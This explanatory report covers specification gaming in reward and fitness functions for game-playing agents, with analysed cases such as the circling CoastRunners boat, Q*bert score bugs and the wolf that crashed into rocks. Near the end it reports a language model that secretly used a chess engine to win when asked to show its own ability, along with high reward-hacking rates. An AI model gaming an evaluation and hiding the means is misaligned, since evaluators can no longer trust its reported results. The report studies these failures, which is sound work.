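# How Reward and Fitness Functions Lead Game-Playing Agents to Exploits and Dead Ends

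## How a number selects a game-playing agent

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses inputs, such as which button to press, where to steer or which piece to move. Designers of learning agents mostly write a rule that turns play into a number, such as the game's score or the distance run, instead of writing down how to play. An algorithm then tries many ways of playing and keeps whatever raises the number. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014), a survey of one branch of this work, describes a checkers program that reached human master level this way. The same approach has produced a racing boat that circled for points and never finished the course. In both cases, the number was the only information the algorithm had about what the designer wanted.

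### Agents, episodes and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy can be as simple as a table with entries such as "if there is a pit ahead, jump". More often it is a neural network, a formula that takes in pixels or a few measurements and outputs an action. The formula's many adjustable numbers are called weights. An episode is one play of the game, from the start to a win, a death or the time limit.

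A reward function gives the agent a number at each step of the episode, say +1 for picking up a coin, −1 for taking damage and 0 otherwise. The sum of these numbers over the episode is the return. Many methods count later rewards for less, using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than 0.01 per cent, so a reward at the end of a long level can add almost nothing to the sum. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The definition uses the expected sum because games involve chance, and one lucky episode is weak evidence for a good policy.

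A fitness function is coarser than a reward function because it scores a whole episode with a single number. That number may be the return or anything else a program can measure, such as metres run or levels completed.

### One generation of evolution

An evolutionary algorithm uses fitness to choose which candidates to breed, roughly as a horse breeder uses speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison and gives the example of a legged robot, whose fitness function might measure how far it walks before it falls. The algorithm then breeds together the controllers that took the robot farthest.

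*The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, describes the cycle. The program starts with a population of, for example, 100 candidates and sets their parameters at random, so almost all of them play terribly. Each candidate plays and receives a fitness score, which the program uses to select parents. Truncation selection keeps only the top fraction, such as the best 20. Tournament selection draws a small group at random and picks its fittest member. Roulette-wheel selection gives every candidate some chance of becoming a parent, and fitter candidates a larger one. Truncation tends to settle on a solution quickly but reduces the variety in the population.

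The parents then produce offspring. Crossover takes some parameters from one parent and the rest from another, and mutation changes a few of them slightly at random. The offspring replace all or part of the old population, and the process repeats until a candidate reaches a target fitness or a set number of generations has passed. The algorithm never needs information about why a candidate did well.

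Neuroevolution applies this loop to neural networks. In the simplest version, the programmer fixes the shape of the network and puts all its weights in one list, which the algorithm mutates and recombines with others. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves the shape as well. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the next chapter of the same textbook, explains that NEAT begins with networks that connect inputs straight to outputs, and that mutations occasionally insert a new neuron or connection. NEAT also sorts the population into species of similar networks, which gives an unusual network some time to improve before the current best players crowd it out.

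The way a designer calculates fitness from episode scores can matter as much as what those scores measure. The textbook's example is a simulated two-legged walker on random terrain, where a weak walker can score high by luck if it gets an easy map. When each candidate's fitness was its average score over 16 episodes, the final policy averaged more than 300 points over 100 trials, the threshold for solving the task. With the same points system but no averaging, the best agent scored only about 220 to 230.

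Not every evolutionary method throws away the losers. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant that learns from the whole population. It keeps one central list of weights $\theta$, makes $n$ noisy copies of it, runs an episode with each copy and records the return $F_i$. The next centre is

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

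where $\epsilon_i$ is the random noise in copy $i$, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ the length of the step. On average, the centre moves towards the copies with the higher returns. Everything that the algorithm takes from an episode is in $F_i$, a single number, however many thousand actions the episode contained.

### Learning from rewards during play

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single policy using the rewards that arrive during play. The agent acts with some randomness, and the algorithm makes an action more likely when it is followed by more reward than predicted. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from each situation. If a jump over a pit takes the agent to a situation with a higher estimate than the one it left, the algorithm can make that jump more likely before the episode ends.

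Evolution usually works from one total per episode, while reinforcement learning works from rewards step by step, and this difference matters most for later cases. The reward can be zero on nearly all steps, and some methods wait for the end of the episode, so the textbook's statement that reinforcement learning requires a reward at every timestep is a little too strong if it suggests a useful reward each time. But where intermediate rewards exist, reinforcement learning can use their timing. For example, a player might collect nine coins with neat jumps but also run into every wall on the way. An evolutionary algorithm with coins as its fitness receives the number nine, and the collisions pass to the offspring along with the jumps. A reinforcement learner receives nine separate rewards, each shortly after the jump that earned it.

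According to *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one disadvantage of evolution is that gradient methods, which compute the direction in which to change each weight, extract more information from every timestep or episode. On most Atari games, the evolution strategy used by Salimans's team matched the final performance of A3C, a well-known reinforcement-learning method of the time, but needed roughly three to ten times as much data. With about equal computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

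Part of the reason is that credit for individual steps is hard to assign when rewards come late. The textbook compares the problem to a disappointing year-end bonus, in which the employee gets one number and has to work out which of a year's actions caused it. For the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of individual actions, Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in the estimated direction of improvement grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the episode. The corresponding term for their evolution strategy does not depend on episode length. Discounting reduces the noise for reinforcement learning but biases the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects.

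### Why designers reward something other than winning

The designer of a game-playing agent often just wants it to win, so the obvious score is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. But at the start of training no agent wins, so they all score 0.

In an invented platform game, the level is 100 metres long, with a flag at the end, a pit every ten metres and a limit of 60 seconds. A random player has a one in five chance of clearing each of the nine pits. If the pits were independent, which they would not be in a real game, the chance of clearing all nine would be $(1/5)^9$, or about one in two million. A population of 100 random players would then produce a winner about once in 20,000 generations. Until then, every candidate has fitness 0 and selection is random. In the evolution strategy's formula, every $F_i$ is 0, so the sum is 0 and the weights do not change. Salimans and colleagues state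 that any improvement requires some members of the population to achieve a better return than others. Reinforcement learning does no better, because rewards that are all zero give it no basis for preferring one action to another.

If fitness is the distance run, selection can favor some players in the same population over others from the first generation. About 20 of the 100 players clear the first pit, about four clear the second, and perhaps one clears the third.

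That is the reason to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Risi and Togelius list many from published work, including the average score in Ms. Pac-Man, waypoints visited in car racing, kills in the shooter Quake II, and how long a team keeps the ball in a simplified football game. Other proxies add reward for each second of survival or subtract it for each second of play. A designer can also keep the reward for winning and add smaller rewards for steps towards it, which is called reward shaping.

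Two-player games are a partial exception. When two equally bad players meet, one will often win, so even a beginner's win rate is informative. Risi and Togelius describe how coevolution uses this by drawing opponents from the evolving population, so that the opposition improves along with the player. A solitary runner facing nine pits has no opponents to provide this gradual increase in difficulty.

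### Three players and two fitness functions

The platform level now has 20 coins, ten in the first fifteen metres and the rest along the way to the flag, with the last one right beside it. Three candidates from an early generation play one episode each. Ada runs at full speed and falls into the fourth pit. Ben hops around near the start, collecting coins until time runs out. Cleo plays carefully and is standing at the edge of the third pit when time runs out.

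| Candidate | Distance (metres) | Coins | Reached the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | 2 | no |
| Ben | 15 | 9 | no |
| Cleo | 30 | 5 | no |

Suppose the algorithm keeps only the best candidate as the parent of the next generation. If fitness is distance, the parent is Ada, and the next generation consists of slightly altered sprinters. Her fall doesn't lower her fitness, because distance includes no penalty for dying. If fitness is coins, the parent is Ben, and the next generation hops near the start. If fitness rewards only reaching the flag, all three tie at zero.

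Even when a designer combines the two measures, the weight given to coins determines which agent becomes the parent. If fitness is metres plus $w$ points per coin, Ada scores $40 + 2w$, Ben $15 + 9w$ and Cleo $30 + 5w$. Ada is the parent if $w$ is below about 3.3, and Ben is if it is above 3.75. Cleo might look the most promising to a human coach, but comes first only in the narrow range between those values. A designer who chooses 5 points per coin because it is a round number selects Ben, probably without realizing that this choice decides the outcome.

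### When the number and the intention part

Reaching the flag is the intended objective of this game. The specification is the reward or fitness function plus the rules of the episode, such as the time limit and what counts as the end. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, gave the standard definition of specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This report also calls such behaviour an exploit. The word implies no malice or cunning, because the agent has simply ended up with behaviour that scores well.

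Whether an exploit counts as a fault depends on why the agent was trained. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole has succeeded, because it achieved the objective it was given. The same exploit is a problem for someone who wanted the agent to do the intended task.

Goodhart's law is the wider principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people or algorithms optimise it directly. Lehman and colleagues think that experimenters routinely overestimate how well their chosen quantity measures the success they have in mind, and that a loophole is often easier to evolve than the real skill. Risi and Togelius, by contrast, argued that a plain game score, unlike a mixture of several measures, typically cannot be exploited, because the only way to get a high score is to play well.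 The circling boat and an agent that repeatedly used a bug in the arcade game Q*bert to score points have since made that claim hard to defend as a general rule.

Bad play can result from specification gaming or from a failed search, and the two can look identical on the screen. Suppose fitness is the number of coins collected and, after many generations, the best player still never leaves the first fifteen metres. If each coin reappears ten seconds after a player takes it, circling there for the full minute could yield around 60 coins, against about 20 for a straight run to the flag. The reward is then higher for the unwanted behaviour, which is a specification failure. If the coins do not reappear, a player can collect 20 by going all the way to the flag but at most ten by staying near the start. The reward is then higher for the intended behaviour, but the algorithm has not found it, which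 is a search failure. The cause is often a local optimum, a behaviour that every small change makes worse.

The remedy for a search failure is a better search, or a reward that makes the way to the flag easier to find. But a better search can make a specification failure worse, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, as Krakovna and colleagues warn.

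## Exploits of the game's own score

A coin-collecting agent that never leaves the start of its level may be earning as much reward as it can, or it may have missed a better strategy. Comparing its score with what the intended behaviour would have earned under the same reward distinguishes the two cases. It is a specification failure if the intended behaviour would have scored less, and a search failure if it would have scored more.

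Most of the scores in the cases below come from games that companies designed for human players, so they are a fair test of Risi and Togelius's view that a plain game score is hard to exploit.

### Comparing two scores

Let $S$ be the agent's score, and $S^*$ the highest score possible under the same rules for play that achieves the intended objective. A specification failure means $S > S^*$, and a search failure means $S < S^*$. Neither definition depends on the highest score possible when exploits are allowed.

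$S^*$ is often unknown. Atari games, for example, don't come with a proof of how many points intended play can earn. But bounds on $S^*$ are often enough to identify a search failure or a specification failure. Any recorded game played as intended gives a lower bound, so a single such run by a human that beats the agent's score establishes a search failure. Establishing a specification failure requires an upper bound, meaning an argument that even the best intended play can't reach the agent's score. In the invented coin level, counting the coins on the way to the flag provides that bound.

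*A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) describes neural networks evolved to play 61 Atari 2600 games. In the shooting game Beam Rider, an agent learned to flick the joystick left and right to stay between lanes, where attacks could not hurt it. It had to leave this refuge to fire back, and it scored less than the best human player. Because a higher score was possible, the trick counts as a search failure, even though the designers never meant anyone to hide there. In Kung Fu Master, an agent sat still and hit enemies as they came to it instead of exploring the map. It scored 99,800 points, against a best reported human score of 65,130. This looks like a specification failure, but the human record doesn't establish the highest possible score, and a better fighter who explored might still pass 99,800.

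The intended objective can also be vague. Designers rarely write it down, and if they could do so precisely, they might have used it as the reward. Evaluators can deal with this by stating the intended objective before comparing scores, and by trying more than one version if people disagree about it. The vagueness is harmless if every reasonable version leads to the same verdict. Otherwise, the dispute is about what the designer wanted, and further experiments on the agent won't settle it.

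A search failure in this sense isn't always the fault of the search algorithm. One video accompanying *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* shows an agent in Ms. Pac-Man that hunts ghosts aggressively and leaves pellets uneaten. The software that turned the screen into inputs did not detect pellets, so the agent could not see them, and the paper suggests that this may explain its interest in ghosts. The score could have favoured clearing the maze, even though the agent seemed to have found where the big rewards were.

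### The boat in the lagoon

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

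The reinforcement-learning agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

That comparison with humans, though it is the figure people usually repeat, doesn't settle whether the boat is a specification failure. The human players were presumably trying to win a race, and someone who cared only for points might have scored more without leaving the course. Clark and Amodei's more important claim is that the agent scored higher than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way. This puts a ceiling on $S^*$ and makes the boat a specification failure. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), agree, saying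 that the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. They treat the targets as a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI describes them as the way the game keeps score.

The evidence is thin because the post includes a video but no raw scores, no number of training runs and no explanation of how the ceiling was established. The claim is still plausible because targets that reappear can keep giving points until the episode ends, while an ordinary run moves on from each stretch of the course.

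How the boat's behaviour is classified also depends on how precisely the designers' intention is stated. Suppose they had wanted the boat to finish, no matter when, and episodes had a fixed length. The boat could then circle in the lagoon for most of the episode and leave just in time to finish, hitting more targets on the way. If that scored more than circling to the end, the agent's behaviour would count as a search failure under this looser intention. OpenAI's description of the goal includes the word "quickly", which rules out the looser reading.

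### Two ways to score in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and has to change the colour of every cube by landing on it, while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s to train agents for this and seven other Atari games. The policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, and its input was the screen. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 noisy copies of the network, played one episode with each, kept the 50 highest scorers and used their weighted average as the next network. A training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

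Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after the first death so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Each episode could last up to 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames, which is a little under half an hour of play.

One agent gathered some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it to its death. The agent earned points for the kill and repeated the cycle. Published accounts differ on why it did not run out of lives. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life by jumping, but the points for the kill earn it another. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attribute it to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. In both accounts, the agent ends each cycle with as many lives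 as it had before, and only the frame limit stops it.

Another agent completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, for a reason the researchers could not identify. The cubes blinked and the agent gained points rapidly, reaching nearly a million by the frame limit. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best score by a program at around 24,000.

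The table gives the average scores of three training runs for each algorithm, ordered from best to worst in each column. The comparison algorithm is the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, which the Freiburg researchers rebuilt.

| Training run | Simple strategy, after 2 hours | Simple strategy, after 10 hours | Salimans's strategy, after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 12,775 |
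| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 5,137 | 4,300 |

No single game scored close to the average of 263,242. Each average covers 30 evaluation games played with the same weights. The games differed only in the random number of idle steps, up to 30, before the agent took control. In 22 of the 30 games, the agent failed to trigger the blinking bug and scored low. The 30 scores add up to about 7.9 million points, so the agent must have averaged close to a million in the other eight.

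When the aim is the highest average score, an exploit this unreliable can still do far better than steady play. If the bug yields a million points, it needs to work only about one time in 40 to beat a steady 24,000. The training method probably also favored the exploit. Each noisy copy played just one episode, so one lucky game was enough to put a copy at the top of the ranking, whatever it would have scored in the next 29.

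The blinking bug is about as clear a case of specification failure as Atari games provide, although nobody has shown that flawless ordinary play couldn't reach a million points in half an hour. To do so, a player would have to score about 600 points per second and finish with roughly 40 times the previous record for a program.

The baiting loop is harder to classify because Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no separate score for it. If it came from one of the runs in the table, it averaged at most about 16,700 points, less than the 24,000 that another program had already reached. In that case, the agent had settled for a safe source of points when ordinary play would have earned more. That would make the loop a search failure, even though it looks as perverse as the blinking bug.

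Lehman and colleagues sorted 32 anecdotes about digital evolution into four groups, and they placed Q\*bert among the bugs that evolution exposed, not among the badly chosen fitness functions. The distinction is useful for repairs, because a programmer can fix a bug without changing the score. It matters less for explaining the agent's behaviour, because the reward depends on the game's code as much as on the scoring rule, and here the two together gave more reward for the wrong behaviour. Players had not reported the bug in decades. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", though he was not familiar with the code of the version that the researchers used.

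An experimenter who uses the game's own score as the reward still has to decide whether to clip it. Some reinforcement-learning experiments clip rewards so that a large bonus counts for no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they connect this with agents that pursued the largest rewards, sometimes at the cost of the main objective. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived, but it could not tell when the invincibility ran out. Clipping would have changed the reward function, and the same behaviour might have earned the agent much less.

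### Scores without end

Hausknecht and colleagues had found endless loops in Atari games four years earlier. For each game, they evolved a population of 100 networks over 150 generations. A network's fitness was its score in a single episode, which ended when the game did or after 50,000 frames (about thirteen minutes). In Krull, Elevator Action and Gopher, agents found ways to score indefinitely, so only the frame limit ended their episodes.

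The Krull agent went in a loop. It earned an extra life by surviving a scene called the Widow of the Web, lost that life crossing a desert on horseback, and returned to the web. Hausknecht and colleagues suspect a design flaw, because most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that get further apart. Under that scheme, an agent that loses one life per lap eventually runs out of lives. If a lap earns 5,000 points and extra lives come at 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 points, the agent regains its lost life on each of the first two laps, but the next life takes two laps to earn and the one after that takes four. Krull awarded a life for finishing a scene, so the agent could regain its lost life on every lap and continue indefinitely. The baiting loop in Q\*bert has the same structure, on the account in which the agent loses a life by jumping.

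In Elevator Action, the agent defeated enemies by repeating a sequence of timed jumps and ducks. In the video, bullets sometimes touch the agent and the death animation begins, but the agent doesn't die. Hausknecht and colleagues think this may be a bug. In Gopher, where the player guards carrots from a gopher, the agent protected its last carrot by reacting very quickly and hitting hard with a shovel. The researchers doubt that a human could keep this up for long.

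Endless scoring is not necessarily a sign of a specification failure. The frame limit makes every score finite, so a loop beats the best ordinary play only if it earns more points in thirteen minutes. Ordinary play may also be able to continue indefinitely. The Gopher agent, for example, scores endlessly because it is good at guarding the carrot, which is the player's task, so it plays well, at least by the game's only standard.

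*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018) includes a table of scores for Krull. A network that Hausknecht's team evolved to play from raw pixels scored 12,601 points, compared with 2,395 for a professional human games tester and between 5,560 and 8,052 for five reinforcement-learning agents. The table does not show which of these players used the loop, and a player could beat the tester's score without it. A specification failure is therefore likely in Krull but not established, and even less is certain about Elevator Action.

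The same experiments revealed a less visible way to score, which was to memorise moves. The games began in the same state every time and involved no chance, so a fixed sequence of moves always had the same result. To find out how much the agents relied on memorisation, Hausknecht and colleagues gave some networks a fixed stream of random noise in place of the screen. These networks still scored far better than random play, and about as well as agents trained with SARSA, an older reinforcement-learning method that did get information from the game. A high score on a game without chance is therefore weak evidence that an agent reacts to what happens in it. Networks that received the positions of objects on the screen scored higher still, so information about the game generally did help. The random idle steps in the Q\*bert evaluation guard against this kind of memorised play, and they may be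 why the blinking bug failed so often.

### The keys of Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. Rewards are so rare that the game has become a standard test of exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports a previously undocumented exploit in the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform. If the agent jumps left off the right-hand rope and hits the skull's platform while carrying a key, it loses the key and receives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can repeat this without limit.

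Their method was especially vulnerable to such a loop. It runs 128 copies of the game, in four groups of 32, and plays short bursts of mostly random actions in each. It then picks the surviving copy with the highest accumulated score as the winner, breaking ties in favour of the one with the least familiar screen. Copies in which the agent has died restart from the winner's position. At regular intervals the whole group restarts from there, and any group that has fallen behind the overall leader moves to the leader's position. A copy that cashes in a key through the bug therefore has the highest score for the moment, and its position spreads to the other copies. Mhammedi and Cohan write that the loop traps the agent in the same level and prevents further exploration.

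They blocked it with a check that runs whenever the agent receives a positive reward. The program first compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room. If they match, it checks the last four frames for a burst of movement around the rope, which indicates the jump. If it finds one, it marks the copy as dead. The copy keeps its score but can never be the winner, and the next restart replaces it.

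The check makes sense whether or not the loop was a specification failure. To tell if it was, we would need the score of a search without the check, which the paper doesn't give. The loop yields unlimited points, but slowly, because the agent has to wait for the key. Going on to later levels yields a lot of points. With the check in place, exploration averaged about 98,000 points, and the policies that Mhammedi and Cohan then trained from the recorded games averaged about 196,000. If the loop earns less than that in the same time, the intended play scores higher, and a greedy rule for choosing winners kept the search from finding it.

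In a well-known exploit, a player stays in a treasure room and repeats a particular sequence of actions to collect 1,000 points at a time, indefinitely. When evaluating their policies, Mhammedi and Cohan discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000. They allowed another trick, which some of their best policies use. Instead of travelling to distant rooms for keys, these policies move back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the first key reappears, which sometimes lets them finish a level sooner. Mhammedi and Cohan count this as a feature of the game, since certain levels require the first room's key several times.

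The distinction is sound whether or not a programmer meant the key to reappear, because waiting for the key gets the agent through the level, while the treasure-room trick keeps it in place. But allowing the wait means that the best result, an average of 263,111 points in one run, is due partly to waiting at the first door, as well as to exploration.

### Hard cases for the definition

A surprising strategy isn't necessarily an exploit. In Breakout the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The best agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved makes a hole at one side of the wall and shoots the ball through it, which earns many points from one bounce. Agents trained by reinforcement learning had already found much the same strategy. Somebody who expected the agent to work through the wall row by row might feel cheated, but the object of the game is to break bricks and the tunnel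 breaks them faster. With the intended objective achieved, there is no failure for the test to classify. (The evolved agent had a different weakness. Its best training run averaged only about 106 points, because from many starting positions it quickly lost the ball.)

Rewarding wins instead of points can also lead to exploits. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entrant evolved a neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. The network evolved to open with such a move, which won many games because the opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

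A win counts the same however the player gets it, so a brilliant honest player could have earned the same score from those matches. When the scores tie, the specification gives the search no reason to prefer skill, so the search keeps whichever way of winning it finds first, and crashing an opponent took only a single move. It seems right to blame the specification in such cases for failing to reward the unwanted behaviour less than skilled play, even though it does not reward it more.

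Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the Atari task only as maximising cumulative reward by playing the game, and they list the discovery of the Q\*bert bug among their contributions. By that objective the blinking cubes are a very good result, in line with Krakovna and colleagues' point about researchers who compare learning algorithms. But people who read a table of Atari scores usually want to learn how well an algorithm plays, and the score of 263,242 is useless for that purpose. Chrabaszcz and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing algorithms with a rank-based test, in which a million points counts for no more than any other score above the opponent's. Whether the same behaviour is a success or specification gaming depends on the purpose it is judged against.

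In 2004, Chan, Denzinger and colleagues deliberately searched for exploits in FIFA-99, a football game from Electronic Arts, in *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*. They evolved fixed sequences of commands, such as pass, shoot and move left, that did not react to events on the pitch. Lower fitness scores were better. A sequence succeeded if it led from the kick-off to a goal without the ball going out or reaching the other team, and its fitness was the number of commands before the goal. For an unsuccessful sequence, the program multiplied the ball carrier's distance from the opponent's goal at each step by a penalty for that zone of the pitch and added up the results, with a very large penalty for losing the ball. The researchers set the zone penalties slightly higher near the goal to keep play in midfield longer and catch the defenders off guard.

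Early trials had little success. Chan and colleagues then aimed most of the mutations and crossovers at the command that had lost the ball, and the search produced around 100 sequences that scored in at least 80 of 100 repeats. In one of them, a winger kicks the ball towards the goal line near the corner. The defender slows down as if the ball were going out, and the winger catches up with it and centres it to a free player, who scores. The researchers thought this realistic and rather amusing as a single event, but objected that it worked repeatedly and the defender never learned.

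These goals exploit FIFA-99 but not the fitness function, which was designed to reward them. The same moves would be specification gaming if a designer had wanted an agent that plays good football and had rewarded it for goals. The bug hunt did have a loophole, however. At first the researchers accepted any sequence that scored in all ten of its evaluation runs, but some of these failed when replayed. FIFA-99's random numbers were not very random when a program requested many of them in a short time, so ten runs in quick succession were a weaker test than they appeared. The researchers added the 100 repeats, with pauses in between, to fix this. *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (2022) describes a later game-testing tool that rewards neural networks for reaching chosen statements in a game's source code, so that they learn to play as a by-product.

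With language models, the instructions usually state the intention, and a single word can matter a lot. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays a game against a strong chess program. The prompt described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and did not disclose the engine in its final output. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of 5 games and lost them all. By the comparison of scores, this is a specification failure, because the grading rewarded using the engine over honest play. Hoang argues that Astra may have counted its tools as part of its ability, and that missing an implicit rule differs from knowingly breaking one. The samples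 are small. Hoang also tried 41 prompts to find a shorter wording that worked, and Brendan Long objected in a reply that a user needs to know beforehand that the system will do what is intended. An explicit request does not always help either. For a different task, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a rate of reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) of 80 per cent with the original prompt and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

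## Time penalties and rewards for survival

A time penalty lowers an agent's reward or fitness for each step or second of play, and designers mostly use it to make the agent hurry. In Abmarl's *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, part of the documentation of a simulation library, several foragers gather resources on a map and each receives a small penalty for taking too long. This encourages them to collaborate, because the faster they collect everything, the smaller their penalties. MarI/O, a program that evolves players for Super Mario World, subtracts time from distance, and some agents for the running game QWOP get a bonus for speed. A survival reward does the opposite of a time penalty, giving the agent a positive reward for every step it stays alive.

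Both rewards also change how much the agent gains or loses by ending the episode, which can matter more than their effect on speed.

### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps and its rewards add up to $G$. The designer now adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step, negative for a time penalty and positive for a survival reward. Without discounting, the new return is

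$$G' = (r_1 + c) + (r_2 + c) + \dots + (r_T + c) = G + cT$$

If all episodes last equally long, $cT$ is the same for every behaviour and the ranking stays as it was. The constant is also harmless in a discounted game that never ends, where it adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to everything. But in many games the agent can end the episode by winning or dying. Behaviour A then beats behaviour B only if

$$G_A - G_B > c\,(T_B - T_A)$$

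A time penalty therefore favours whichever behaviour finishes sooner, and a quick death counts as finishing.

In the platform level with the three players, suppose Ada's fall ended her episode after 20 seconds, while Ben and Cleo played for the full 60. With distance as fitness, Ada has 40 points, Cleo 30 and Ben 15. A survival reward of $c$ per second changes these scores to $40 + 20c$, $30 + 60c$ and $15 + 60c$, so careful Cleo overtakes Ada once $c$ exceeds 0.25. A time penalty widens Ada's lead.

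The effect is worse if fitness rewards only the flag and the designer subtracts 0.1 per second. Ben and Cleo now score −6 and Ada −2, while a player who runs straight into the first pit after five seconds gets the highest score in the population, −0.5. All players tied at zero without the penalty, but selection now favours early deaths until somebody reaches the flag. Whether this is a specification failure depends on what the flag is worth. A 40-second run to the flag loses 4 points to the time penalty, so it beats the quick death only if the flag is worth more than 3.5. If the flag is worth 1, the reward is misspecified because dying early scores higher than winning. Winning scores far higher if the flag is worth 100, and the problem is then that the population has not yet learned to reach it.

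### The wolf that ran into rocks

The best-known case of a backfiring time penalty comes from a Chinese game in which wolves hunt sheep. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, gives the rewards as +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for each second of delay. The designers wanted the wolves to catch as many sheep as possible. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves were getting worse at this and had learned to end their lives by running into a rock. The story went viral among people who saw their own burnout in it. One commenter compared the wolves to temporary workers and the sheep to promotions and bonuses they would never get.

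Ignoring the time it takes to reach the rock, a crash costs 1 point. A chase that lasts $t$ seconds and catches nothing costs $0.1t$, so crashing beats any fruitless chase longer than 10 seconds. But some chases succeed. If the wolf catches a sheep with probability $p$ and an average chase lasts $t$ seconds, hunting is better than crashing when

$$10p - 0.1t > -1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{t - 10}{100}$$

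If the average chase lasts 20 seconds, the wolf needs to succeed more than 10 per cent of the time for hunting to score better than crashing into a rock. At 60 seconds, it needs to succeed more than 50 per cent of the time. Crashing is better than a certain sheep only if the chase takes more than 110 seconds. ChinAI doesn't give the length of a typical chase, so the 20 seconds are an assumption, but it seems unlikely that a skilled wolf would need almost two minutes per sheep. A competent wolf should therefore hunt, which makes the crash a search failure, although people often retell it as a case where the reward favoured suicide.

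The formula also suggests how the wolf got stuck. An untrained wolf catches almost nothing, so it gets a higher return by running into a rock than by hunting. Once it does this at the start of most episodes, it rarely catches anything and has little experience from which to learn to hunt. The crash is a local optimum because hunting slightly more lowers the wolf's return, and only hunting much better would raise it.

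Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and that with more iterations the results improved and the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep. No published catch rates support this account, but it is consistent with the reward arithmetic. If crashing had earned the higher reward, longer training should have made the wolf crash into rocks more reliably.

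The wolf's reward was still poorly suited to a beginner. If the penalty for a crash had been 2 points, crashing would have been no better than a fruitless 20-second chase, and the wolf would have had less reason to give up before it could hunt. The designers could also have let the episode continue after a collision. *Rewards and Episodes*, Trouillet's tutorial for the simulation platform GAMA, gives a forager +100 for food, −1 for each step and −5 for hitting a wall. The proportions are fairly similar to the wolf's, but the episode ends only when the forager finds food or reaches the step limit. A forager that hits a wall loses 5 points and still loses a point for each further step, so it has nothing to gain by crashing.

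### Step costs in a world small enough to solve

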